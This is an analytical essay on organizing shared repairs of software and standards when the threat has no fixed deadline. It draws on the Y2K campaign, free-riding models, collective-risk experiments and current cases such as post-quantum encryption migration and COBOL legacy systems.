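# Mobilizing the repair of shared computer systems when the threat has no deadline

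## What a deadline does for a shared repair job

Thousands of organizations run on the same software and technical standards. A bank, a hospital and a shoe shop may use the same free code in their websites, send data under the same internet addressing scheme and protect it with the same encryption. When shared software or a shared standard turns out to be faulty, nobody owns all the copies, so each organization has to find and fix the fault in its own systems at its own expense. Some cannot do this until others have.

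The best-known shared repair job with a deadline is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save space, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so after 31 December 1999 many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s correcting them, and the date passed with only minor disruption. Security people have seen that deadline as an advantage ever since. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (January 2000), Clay Hollister, chief information officer of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, called computer security "a much harder problem to manage than Y2K", because nobody could tell who would attack or when. In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave two reasons why Y2K went well, its "hard deadline" and national-level resources.

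The comparison came back in 2026 because AI systems had begun to find software faults faster than companies and governments could fix them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) cite a count in *Bugmageddon?* of more than 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws by 13 November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Almost none of these flaws will cause a failure on a particular day.

### The basic terms, with a fleet of vans

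*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares maintaining software to maintaining company vehicles. To extend the comparison, suppose a delivery firm runs 200 vans, and thieves discover that the door lock on one model opens with a bent strip of metal. The bad lock is a vulnerability, or flaw for short, meaning a defect that an attacker can use. The manufacturer designs a better lock and sends it to every owner. The software equivalent is a patch, a change that removes a flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Remediation is the whole job of finding every van with the bad lock, at this firm and every other that bought the model, and either fitting the new lock or getting rid of the van.

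Parking each van with its doors hard against a wall is a workaround. It takes little effort and makes the repair less urgent, but it doesn't fix the lock.

Now suppose the lock came from a free design that one enthusiast publishes and looks after in the evenings. A great deal of software depends on people like this, called maintainers. They look after open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and decide which fixes go in, often without pay. The firm also has a 1988 refrigerated truck that serves its biggest customer. Nobody makes parts for it, the one mechanic who understands it is about to retire, and a new truck would cost a year's profit. The truck is a legacy system, meaning one that is old, still in use, expensive to change and hard to replace. Computers can last as long as trucks, as GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) shows. In 2019 GAO, the audit office of the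 US Congress, identified ten critical federal legacy systems that were between about 8 and 51 years old.

Finally, the firm might put up a fence, fit alarms and stop leaving parcels in the vans overnight, all before anyone has stolen anything. The computing equivalent is hardening, which means making systems harder to break into before an attack.

Official definitions of remediation differ, which matters to anyone who has to report progress. NIST's *remediation* entry, in its glossary of security terms, includes "the act of mitigating a vulnerability or a threat", which would let the wall count as a repair. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from a center that coordinates the handling of newly found flaws, follows the US Defense Department in reserving the word for cases where the flaw is gone. The strict sense is better to work with, because an effort that counts workarounds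 as repairs will look finished long before it is. The strict sense also has to include replacement, because some old systems have flaws that their owners cannot remove in any other way, as FedScoop noted in covering a later GAO audit.

Souppaya and Scarfone say an organization can accept the risk of a flaw, reduce it, share it with someone else (such as an insurer) or stop using the software. An organization that decides nothing accepts the risk by default. They also list legitimate reasons for not patching at once, most of which will be just as valid next month. The patch may not exist yet, or the organization may have to test it, wait for a scheduled shutdown or update another program first.

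### Fixed dates, imposed dates and open-ended threats

A fixed date comes from the problem itself, and nobody can move it. Y2K is the standard example. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, wrote of an "immutable deadline" in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020).

An imposed date is a deadline that a regulator, a standards body or a company sets for a threat that has none of its own. Even Y2K, which had its own deadline, was given an earlier one when the White House budget office told federal agencies to have their critical systems ready by the end of March 1999, nine months early. According to GAO, 92 percent of the systems were ready by then, and 11 agencies missed the date for at least some of theirs. Nothing broke when the date passed, and the agencies still had until December to finish.

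Encryption is the clearest current case of a threat with no deadline. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, would break much of the encryption now in use, and nobody knows when one will exist. *Quantum Advantage and Y2K Bug* (Zhang, Miranskyy and Rjaibi, 2019) compares this problem with Y2K. In both, people know the cause, and the fix is simple in principle and hard to carry out, but only with Y2K did they know when the failures would begin. The authorities have therefore picked dates for the switch to new methods. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate the weaker of the older methods by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US executive order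 in force in 2026 sets earlier dates for high-impact federal systems: the end of 2030 for the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. (All of these authors have ties to a company that sells products for the switch, though the dates are public policy.) Officials can change the dates they set, and although this change brought them forward, it could as easily have pushed them back.

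An open-ended threat may cause harm at any time, or never, so no particular day is the last safe one. Break-ins through ordinary software flaws are an example. "Open-ended" describes the threat, whereas "fixed" and "imposed" describe dates, and an imposed date is usually set for an open-ended threat. In October 1999, GAO warned in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that defending systems against attack "on a continuous basis" would raise a much broader array of issues than Y2K had.

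### Four things a date supplies

A deadline gives the parties to a shared repair job, who depend on one another, a reason to start now, a common schedule, a way to test whether the work is complete, and a known day on which someone can be blamed if it isn't.

The reason to start comes out of a subtraction. If the work takes two years and the failures begin on 1 January 2000, the last safe day to start is 1 January 1998, and a manager can put that in front of a board. Without a date there is nothing to subtract from. Each month of delay adds a little risk, the month's other work looks more urgent, and the same comparison will come out the same way the month after. Kevin Walsh of GAO, speaking about old federal systems in a GAO (2025) podcast, said the government had been "kicking this can down the road". (Waiting for others to go first is a further temptation, and a date does not cure it.)

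In practice, people tend to start almost as late as the deadline allows. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes a federal government that began slowly and sped up as the date approached: 21 percent of critical systems in the major agencies were ready in May 1997, and 99.9 percent in December 1999. Companies behaved similarly. Young's *Reflection on Y2K* (2000), which drew on surveys of people involved, found that most firms had put the work off and that even the late starters usually finished in time. Perhaps the work was smaller than the experts feared, or perhaps urgency let managers draft staff they could never have had in a normal year, a practice Young reports. Either way, the date seems to have motivated people to finish much more than to start early.

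A common schedule matters wherever one system cannot change alone. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this mathematically. Each component of a computer network is a point, and an arrow v → w means that v cannot change before w does. If following the arrows leads from v to w and also back from w to v, the two have to change at the same time. Together, v and all the components tied to it in this way form its migration cluster. A component with no such ties is a cluster of one. Two machines that exchange data under one protocol form a cluster of two, because changing only one of them makes the exchange fail. The paper proves that every such network contains at least one component whose cluster depends on nothing outside itself, so there is always somewhere to begin.

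A shared repair may start with a cluster of systems that spans several companies, none of which has the authority to set the date for the others. An outside deadline sets the date without a negotiation. The alternative is to build systems that can handle both the old method and the new one for a while. The companies then don't need a common date, but they also lose much of the pressure to finish.

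Loebenberger and colleagues also show that in any reasonably large project, dependencies will probably force much of the work to be done in sequence, in which case adding staff at the end cannot make up for lost time. Late starters nonetheless succeeded in Y2K, probably because most date repairs took place inside one organization's own programs and firms could get by with testing the connections between them. A late start should be much more dangerous where the parts of a system must change together.

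A deadline also provides a way to test whether the work is done. For Y2K, a technician could set a computer's clock forward to see whether it still worked, and the US housing department tested its riskier connections under both current and future dates. Everyone else's systems were tested when 1 January 2000 arrived. Security repairs have no equivalent test. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that software may at any time contain flaws its users don't know about, and a year without a break-in may mean that the defenses worked or that nobody tried to break in.

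The quiet New Year of 2000 showed that the Y2K repairs had been enough, but it could not show how much of the work had been necessary, and people still argue about that. Emory Miller, an official at the US General Services Administration, told Nextgov that "sometimes the measurement of success is a lack of things." Tom Giammo, a former GAO official, looked at the same outcome and concluded that agencies had acted on emotion, skipped proper risk analysis and wasted a good deal of public money.

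To blame someone for an unfinished repair, people need to know who was in charge and when the work was due. Koskinen called his post "the greatest bag holder job in the world" because people would ask what the fuss had been about if all went well, and would want the name of the man in charge if it went badly. Lower-level managers also understood that they would answer for any program that stopped, according to Anne Reed, then chief information officer of the Agriculture Department. A manager who puts off a security repair runs a much smaller personal risk, since he or she may well have changed jobs by the time somebody breaks in. Miller wanted a single official for information security, on the Y2K model, but Nextgov reported that the Clinton administration had no intention of appointing one.

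### Six cases

The six repair jobs in the table cover all three situations.

| Case | What had to change | Kind of date | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Programs that stored years as two digits | Fixed: 1 January 2000 | Finished on time |
| IPv4 exhaustion | Internet addressing, from the IPv4 scheme, which has too few addresses, to IPv6 | Fixed: the day the free addresses ran out | Unfinished after more than 20 years; the two schemes run side by side, and workarounds let many devices share one old address |
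| SHA-1 | A method of making digital fingerprints, used to vouch for websites and files, that had become too weak | Imposed: standards bodies and browser makers chose the dates | Gone from public web certificates, still present in some older systems |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Encryption and signatures that a large quantum computer could break | Imposed, on an open-ended threat: end of 2030 and end of 2031 for high-impact US federal systems | Under way; Grover and colleagues cite a figure of over half of human web traffic at Cloudflare, a large network company |
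| Memory safety | Code in languages such as C and C++, which allow a program to read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory | None: open-ended threat | Under way in new code; a vast stock of old code remains |
| COBOL | Business and government programs in a language from 1959 that fewer and fewer people know | None: open-ended threat | Of GAO's ten critical legacy systems, several of them in COBOL, agencies had modernized three by February 2025 |

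IPv4 fits its label worst. The addresses were certain to run out, but rationing delayed that, and every existing connection kept working when they did. A fixed date therefore does not guarantee the four things above.

The labels can also change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, with one deadline due on 1 January. The COBOL row may also get a date. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would make agencies list every legacy system and draw up five-year plans to update or retire them, according to CGI (2026), a company that sells such work. The bill followed the audit in which GAO found that only three of the ten modernizations were complete and one had no planned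 completion date.

In Y2K, the fixed date provided all four things. The flaws that AI systems are now finding by the thousand come with no date, so someone has to provide the four deliberately, and it is not clear that anyone can. A regulator can at least announce a date and name a responsible official. It is much harder to see how anyone could test for completion when the flaws are ones nobody has found yet.

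## Find out whose effort counts and how uncertain the date is

Before choosing a date or calling a meeting, whoever organizes a shared repair needs to know whose work decides whether everyone is safe, and whether those people would gain by doing it. The organizer also needs to know whether the uncertainty is about when the harm will come, how bad it will be, or how much repair would prevent it, because people in laboratory experiments respond quite differently to each.

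### Why a sensible owner waits

Suppose a repair costs $100,000, a break-in would cost $1 million, and the chance of a break-in is 5 percent a year until someone makes the repair. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 a year, so the repair pays for itself in two years, and most finance departments would approve it.

Now suppose the owner of the system would bear only a tenth of the loss, and the rest would fall on customers whose records the thieves had taken. The owner's expected loss is 5 a year, and the same repair takes twenty years to pay back. In general, the payback time in years is

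T = C / (p × L × s)

where C is the cost of the repair, p the yearly chance of a break-in, L the whole loss and s the owner's share of it. A firm that insists on payback within three years will make this repair only if it bears at least two thirds of the loss. Liability law is one way of raising s.

When nobody knows p, a manager can also easily use the formula to justify delay. If p could be anything from 1 to 10 percent, even an owner who bears the whole loss gets a payback time between one and ten years, and can pick the figure that suits this year's budget.

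Customers in this example suffer because the owner ignores their losses. Owners may also hold back because they hope to benefit from somebody else's work, which economists call free riding. How much a free rider benefits depends on how the owners' separate efforts combine.

### The sum, the least or the greatest effort

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, builds on work Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983 and uses a walled city to illustrate three possibilities for whose effort counts. If the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's labor, it is a total effort problem. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, it is a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem.

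All three occur in computing. Criminals flood websites with traffic from hijacked computers, and the size of the flood depends roughly on how careful computer owners are as a whole. If an intruder can enter a company network through any neglected machine, the network is only as safe as its least protected machine. When a free program has a flaw, one good patch is enough for everybody, however many people tried to write one.

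In Varian's model, party i gains vᵢ if the system holds, and each unit of its effort costs cᵢ. It chooses its effort xᵢ to maximize P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(F) is the chance that the system holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the parties' efforts. The ratio vᵢ/cᵢ measures a party's gain relative to its cost per unit of effort.

When the outcome depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Each party is content to stop once the total reaches a certain level, and the party with the highest such level will make up any shortfall, so the others have no reason to contribute. A small bank with a lot to lose may therefore do the work expensively while a software company that could do it for a fraction of the cost does nothing. Varian shows that the total always falls short of what would be best for everyone together. The all-or-nothing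 split assumes that the hundredth hour of work costs no more than the first; in practice, several parties would probably do something. Pressure is best directed at whoever can do the work most cheaply.

In a weakest-link problem, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all, and any effort beyond that level is wasted. Urging on firms that already do well therefore achieves nothing. Varian recommends a standard of care that everybody must meet, with a penalty for anyone who falls short. But some laggards can't afford to meet a standard, and paying for their repairs may be cheaper for the others than punishing them.

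A best-shot problem needs one capable party with enough time and money. Pressing anyone else is pointless.

Varian finds that adding parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may be able to do the work cheaply, and makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may find the work very expensive. If all the parties were identical, a weakest-link system would have no shortfall, provided they settled on the best level they were all willing to match. The shortfall comes from differences between the parties, such as those between a bank and a shoe shop on the same network.

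Even identical firms can get stuck, however. Suppose ten of them share a network, and a break-in at any one costs every firm 1,000, though no more than once a year. Each unrepaired firm has a 5 percent chance per year of letting an intruder in, and a repair still costs 100. The first firm to make the repair lowers the yearly chance of a break-in somewhere on the network from 40.1 to 37.0 percent. That is worth about 31.5 a year to it, so the repair takes 3.2 years to pay back. The last firm's repair lowers the chance from 5 percent to zero and pays back in two years. If firms require payback within three years, none will go first. But once two have made the repair, it pays back in 2.9 years for each of the other eight, so they will follow. The organizer therefore has to persuade or subsidize only two firms, and they won't regret it afterwards.

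Whether to publish who has done what also depends on whose effort counts. Varian finds that when parties act in turn and can see earlier choices, a weakest-link group reaches the highest level of security its least willing member will accept. In the total-effort case, acting in turn produces the same security or less, because the first party can let the others see that it has done nothing and leave the job to them.

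Many jobs mix the cases, as Varian notes, and repairing a single flaw can involve all three. Searching a program for flaws is close to total effort, writing the patch is best-shot, and installing it across connected machines is weakest-link. An organizer might reasonably pay one maintainer to write the patch, then spend the rest of the year getting the slowest installers to apply it.

### What groups do when the target or the date is uncertain

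Economists and psychologists have tested how groups respond to the risk of a shared loss, mostly with climate change in mind. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the experiment that many of the others are modeled on. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a study that repeated the game, describes the rules. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 by the end, or €20 each. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the version.

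When the risk was 10 percent, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each, so contributing made little sense. When it was 90 percent, they could expect €4 each, against €20 each in a group that shared the cost equally. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, many missed it narrowly. That was the worst possible result, because the players had paid most of the cost and still faced the loss. These groups knew the target, the date and the odds.

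In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) then asked which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation. They put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost money. Players first proposed a nonbinding group target and made a nonbinding pledge, then contributed once.

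| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold 150, loss somewhere from €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold somewhere from 100 to 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Not knowing how bad the loss would be made no significant difference. Not knowing how much was enough cut contributions by half.

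The price of one expensive chip explains most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, a player who also buys 15 ends up with €32.50, while one who buys none gets €22.75. Buying is better as long as the others can be trusted. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. That is worth at most €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays each player, but the chip costs €1. It is worth up to €2 to the ten players together, so they should all want it bought, but each would rather somebody else bought it.

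Groups that did not know the threshold proposed targets of about 166 chips on average, against about 150 in the other groups, and pledged slightly more per player. But roughly four in five of their players then gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. An organizer who collects pledges for a repair of unknown size should not count them as progress.

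An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than X / (c − b), where X is the loss, c is the price of the chip and b is the payment it brings its buyer. Here that is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five versions of the game, with 100 students in each. With a threshold of exactly 150, eight groups in ten avoided the loss. With a range from 145 to 155, four in ten made certain of avoiding it, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. With a range from 140 to 160, which is wider than 15.8 chips, every group failed, as did every group with a wider range.

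Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could rescue a group halfway through, using 240 people in groups of six at an Australian university. Some groups started with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240 and learned at round six of ten that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised contributions and made a loss less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help. So a somewhat better estimate may change nothing, and groups may find it hard to recover after contributing little early on.

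Uncertainty about the date has a different effect. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) kept Milinski's six players, target of 120 and 90 percent risk, and varied only when the game would end. Twelve groups knew that it would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, a virtual die could end it at any point from round eight, and for 15 groups from round six, with an average of ten rounds in both cases. The more uncertain the end date, the more the groups paid in during the first five rounds. About two in three groups succeeded when the end was fixed or mildly uncertain, but fewer did under high uncertainty. Uncertainty also made contributions less equal, with more players giving either more or less than their fair share, and players in successful groups tended to match what the others had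 given in the round before.

The contrast makes sense. When the target is known and the date isn't, each round of waiting carries a visible risk, and a player can see exactly what remains to be done. When the target itself is unknown, no single contribution seems to buy much. (The sample of 41 groups is small, so the drop under high uncertainty could be partly luck.)

Quantum computers and ordinary flaws therefore look like different problems. In the switch to new encryption, mainly the date is uncertain, which is the more hopeful situation. With ordinary flaws, the amount of repair needed is uncertain too. None of these experiments combined an uncertain date with an uncertain target, but I expect the uncertain target to have the larger effect, because the benefits of contributing early won't persuade people who see no point in contributing at all.

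An organizer can define a finish line, such as a list of systems to replace, even though nobody knows whether it is the right one, but people have to believe in it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to name the threshold because one chosen politically would not have been credible. Where there is no believable natural threshold, they look to treaties that penalize staying out, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

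### Deadlines people set for themselves

*Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, was for more than twenty years the standard evidence that deadlines reduce procrastination. In its best-known experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents. Those with a deadline each week reportedly made 136 corrections on average, against 71 for those with a single deadline at the end. People who set their own deadlines fell in between.

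We can no longer rely on that evidence. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 participants and found that deadlines had no significant effect on errors found, days late or pay. An earlier run with 120 people had given the same result. The replicators lacked the original materials and moved the task online, which could have affected the results. But Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined the original data file and concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. In the group with one final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" with identical scores on all three documents. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Wertenbroch had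 asked for the retraction, and Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

People still want deadlines. In the replication, 93 percent of those who could set their own deadlines did so for each of the first two documents. Interim deadlines also led people to finish tasks earlier but not do them better, and they can backfire. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues (2011), who offered students $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. About 40 percent of students with weekly quotas finished, compared with more than 60 percent of those without. In Hyndman and Bisin's own 2020 experiment, where deadlines allowed no late work, participants put the task off, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time.

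An interim date may help groups reach a common target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a version of Milinski's game with a second target halfway through. Contributions rose as that target approached, fell sharply once it had passed and then rose again, and slightly more groups reached the final target. An organizer who sets interim dates should expect the same drop after each one.

### How far the games apply to firms and governments

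Nearly all of these players were students who played for an hour or so with a few tens of euros at stake. Barrett and Dannenberg count 20 comparable studies, all but one of which used students. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Milinski is nonetheless convinced the game captures the basic interaction in climate talks. Hurlstone and colleagues note that governments, like the players who faced uncertain thresholds, have pledged less than their own stated goal requires. But this is only a resemblance, since governments have plenty of other reasons to pledge too little.

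The games understate firms' ability to cooperate in some ways, because firms can sign contracts, inspect one another's work, drop a careless supplier and lobby for a law, while the players were anonymous and could only exchange numbers. The games also understate the difficulty, because a shared repair may involve thousands of organizations of very unequal size, and nobody can give them a definite range like 100 to 200.

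The harm also differs. In the games, every player in a failing group faced the same loss at the same moment. A firm that ignored the Y2K date would mostly have damaged its own business, so it had reason to act whatever others did, which makes Y2K a poor test of the games. IPv4 is an even worse test, since missing its date cut nobody off.

The exact numbers, such as 15.8 as the point where cooperation collapses, should not be expected to hold outside the laboratory. The direction of the results is more believable, because it follows from what one more unit of effort achieves, and that calculation is the same for a hospital as for a student. The finding most likely to mislead is that uncertainty about the size of the loss does no harm, because Barrett and Dannenberg's players always stood to lose at least €10. A firm that thinks a break-in may never happen is closer to Milinski's players who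 faced a 10 percent risk and had little reason to pay.

### Questions to answer first

- Does safety depend on everyone's effort added together, on the least careful party or on one good piece of work? Does the answer change between finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix?
- What share of the loss would fall on the party that has to pay for the repair, and how many years would it take that party to get its money back?
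- Who has the least to gain for what the work costs? Is that party unwilling, or unable to pay?
- How many have to go first before it pays the others to follow?
- Which is uncertain: the date, the amount of repair needed, or whether there will be any harm at all?
- If there is a date, who suffers when someone misses it?

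## Run a campaign towards a fixed date, as in Y2K

US agencies were badly behind on Y2K with less than three years to go, even though they had a fixed deadline and strong reasons to protect their own systems. They caught up largely because Congress and the White House held them to a series of earlier deadlines.

### The two-digit year and the ways to repair it

Suppose a bank made a three-year loan in 1998 and its program stored the years as 98 and 01. The program would calculate the loan's length as 01 − 98, or −97 years. It might then charge negative interest, reject the loan or stop. Programs that sorted by date would put 00 before 99 and treat the newest invoice as the oldest. Any program that handled future dates could fail early, which is why some firms met the problem years before 2000.

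The leap day caused separate trouble. Years ending in 00 are not normally leap years, but those divisible by 400 are, and some programs left out this exception. Louisiana's system for checking who was entitled to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, did not recognize 29 February 2000 and was out of service for about ten hours, according to GAO.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, listed three options for a faulty system: convert it, replace it or retire it. Programmers had two main ways to convert a system.

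The thorough fix was to widen the year in every date field from two digits to four. In many old files each item sat at a fixed position, so two extra digits pushed everything after them out of place, and every program that read the file had to change too. Where another organization also used the data, somebody had to write a "bridge", a small program that translated between the old format and the new.

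The cheaper way was windowing, which left the stored dates alone and changed the rule for reading them. The programmer chose a pivot, p, and the program then read a two-digit year yy as

2000 + yy if yy < p, and 1900 + yy otherwise.

With a pivot of 50, the program reads 07 as 2007 and 85 as 1985. But the window covers only a hundred years, here 1950 to 2049, so the program reads a pensioner's birth year of 1932 as 2032, and the scheme breaks down in 2050. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) also warned about programs that exchange two-digit years but use different pivots. If a mortgage ends in "40", a program with a pivot of 50 reads that as 2040, and one with a pivot of 30 reads it as 1940.

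Windowing is therefore a workaround, but it got systems through 1 January 2000 as well as a real repair did. Turning the computer's clock back did too, and the senators believed this was the usual fix outside the United States. A fixed date tests only whether a system works on that date, so an organizer who also wants the weakness gone has to check for that separately.

Some of the faulty dates were in chips built into equipment such as lifts, medical devices and power plants. The only solution for these was to replace the hardware, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes.

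### Five phases, counted back from the end

GAO divided the Y2K work into five phases. In the first, awareness, an agency explained the problem to its senior managers, got them to sign a policy, and appointed a program manager, supported by an office and by a contact in each part of the business. Without the senior managers' backing, the computer staff could not move money or negotiate with other organizations.

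The second phase, assessment, began with an inventory. For each system, the agency recorded its purpose, its owner, its programming language, the outsiders it exchanged data with, and whether anyone still had the source code, the original program text that programmers need to make changes. The agency then sorted the systems into those it must repair, those it should repair and those that could wait. This was difficult. Koskinen told GAO that before Y2K no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology, and according to the Senate Special Committee the Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had.

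In the third phase, renovation, programmers converted, replaced or retired the systems, recorded each change and warned everyone who exchanged data with them.

GAO expected the fourth phase, validation, to take over a year and possibly more than half the money. The repairs themselves were mostly simple, but an agency had to test whether scores of altered programs, databases and machines still worked together. It often did this on separate computers to avoid damaging live records. It tested a single program first, then related programs together, then the whole system, and finally the system with real data.

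The fifth phase, implementation, meant putting repaired systems back into use alongside unrepaired ones, sometimes running the old and new versions in parallel. GAO estimated that formal testing catches 80 to 90 percent of software errors and that users find the rest. If a conversion introduced 500 errors, 50 to 100 would remain when the system went into use. For this reason, GAO wanted final testing finished by autumn 1999, and every critical system needed a plan for continuing its work by hand.

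GAO counted back through these phases and set mid-1998 as the end of renovation. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had finished assessment. The other 12, which accounted for about 70 percent of the expected cost, did not yet know what they had to repair.

### How one date became many

Congress was the first to put pressure on federal agencies. In April 1996 a House subcommittee under Stephen Horn held the first hearing on Y2K, and it soon began issuing report cards that graded each agency. The Energy Department told GAO that the grades got senior managers' attention. The government as a whole finished with a B+. Congressional committees held over 100 hearings on Y2K in four years.

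Starting in May 1997, the White House budget office asked the major agencies for quarterly reports. That summer it sorted them into three tiers. Four agencies showed too little evidence of progress, 12 showed some but gave cause for concern, and eight seemed to be on course. In 1998 it told the agencies in the lower two tiers to report monthly. The vice president and Koskinen also met the heads of agencies that were making too little progress. An agency could get out of the extra reporting by catching up, an incentive that any organizer can copy at little cost.

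Early in 1998 the budget office also brought two of its targets forward, one by three months and the other by eight.

| Due | What | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997, then every quarter | Progress report | White House budget office |
| Mid-1998 | Renovation finished | GAO, as advice |
| September 1998, moved from December | Renovation finished | White House budget office |
| March 1999, moved from November | Repaired systems in use | White House budget office |
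| June 1999 | Banks' critical systems tested | Federal bank regulators |
| Autumn 1999 | Final tests with real data finished | GAO, as advice |

Eleven agencies missed the March target. On 14 April the Senate committee held a hearing on what was next "for Those Who Missed the March Deadline". Officials had to explain themselves in public while they still had more than eight months to finish.

In October 1998 Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money for agencies, which Koskinen said let them pay for needs they had discovered late. The government's personnel office allowed agencies to rehire retired staff without cutting their pensions, and to pay up to 25 percent extra to keep people who might leave. To keep agencies from adding to the problem, a purchasing rule generally limited them to products that handled the year 2000 correctly or could be made to.

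The Federal Aviation Administration's Y2K work shows that an agency could recover from a late start. In January 1998 the agency had no central Y2K management, no complete inventory and no schedule. After GAO criticized the agency, it set up a strong program office, and by September 1999 GAO described its progress as excellent.

The budget office's government-wide figures, which rose from 21 to 99.9 percent of critical systems, left out every system that agencies had classed as less important and relied heavily on the agencies' own reports. But auditors did check some of the work, issuing more than 200 reports on Y2K progress in the Defense Department alone.

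### Getting companies to tell each other

The federal government could not give orders to most companies. Instead, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired from February 1998, set up more than 25 working groups, each led by one or more federal bodies, and they worked with over 250 organizations. The council published a quarterly assessment of each major industry's readiness. Regulators could do more in the industries they already oversaw, as the bank deadlines show. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock markets, took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness.

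Each company needed to know whether its suppliers would be ready, but lawyers were telling the suppliers to say nothing. A firm that called its product safe could be sued if the product failed, and competitors who compared test results worried about breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department said in 1998 that sharing Y2K information did not by itself raise an antitrust problem. In October of that year, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited a company's liability for statements made in good faith and eased some antitrust concerns. A second law, in July 1999, restricted lawsuits over Y2K failures.

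The council reported that companies then disclosed more. Several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional meetings to discuss faults and test methods. Banks assessed the telephone companies, the telephone companies assessed the power companies, and the power companies assessed both. Trade associations tracked their members' progress, which, according to the Senate Special Committee, gave firms a reason not to finish last. This put pressure on the slowest firms, which are the right ones to press in a weakest-link problem. It is hard to say how much of this the law caused, since companies would probably have talked more anyway as the date approached.

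Countries also reported on their own readiness. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), funded by the World Bank and working under United Nations auspices, found that national coordinators nearly always predicted the outcome more accurately than outside experts did. The coordinators tended to be cautious because they knew that everybody would see within months whether they had been right. Officials who report on security have no fixed date when their reports will be tested in this way. The center also found that bland assurances did not calm the public, but details about system readiness and backup plans did.

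### What failed and what the work cost

A ground station that processed data from a US intelligence satellite failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time, and was not fully back until 3 January. At eight sites, a system that warns air traffic controllers of dangerous low-level winds stopped for about two hours. By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. The Senate Special Committee compiled hundreds of other reports from around the world, though it could not verify them all:

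- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.
- Some shops charged credit card customers twice.
- A registry office system in England recorded births in 1900.
- The chocolate maker Godiva lost its computers, including the tills in its New York shop, for about three hours.

Nobody knows the full number of Y2K faults, because companies had no reason to publicize those they had already fixed. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

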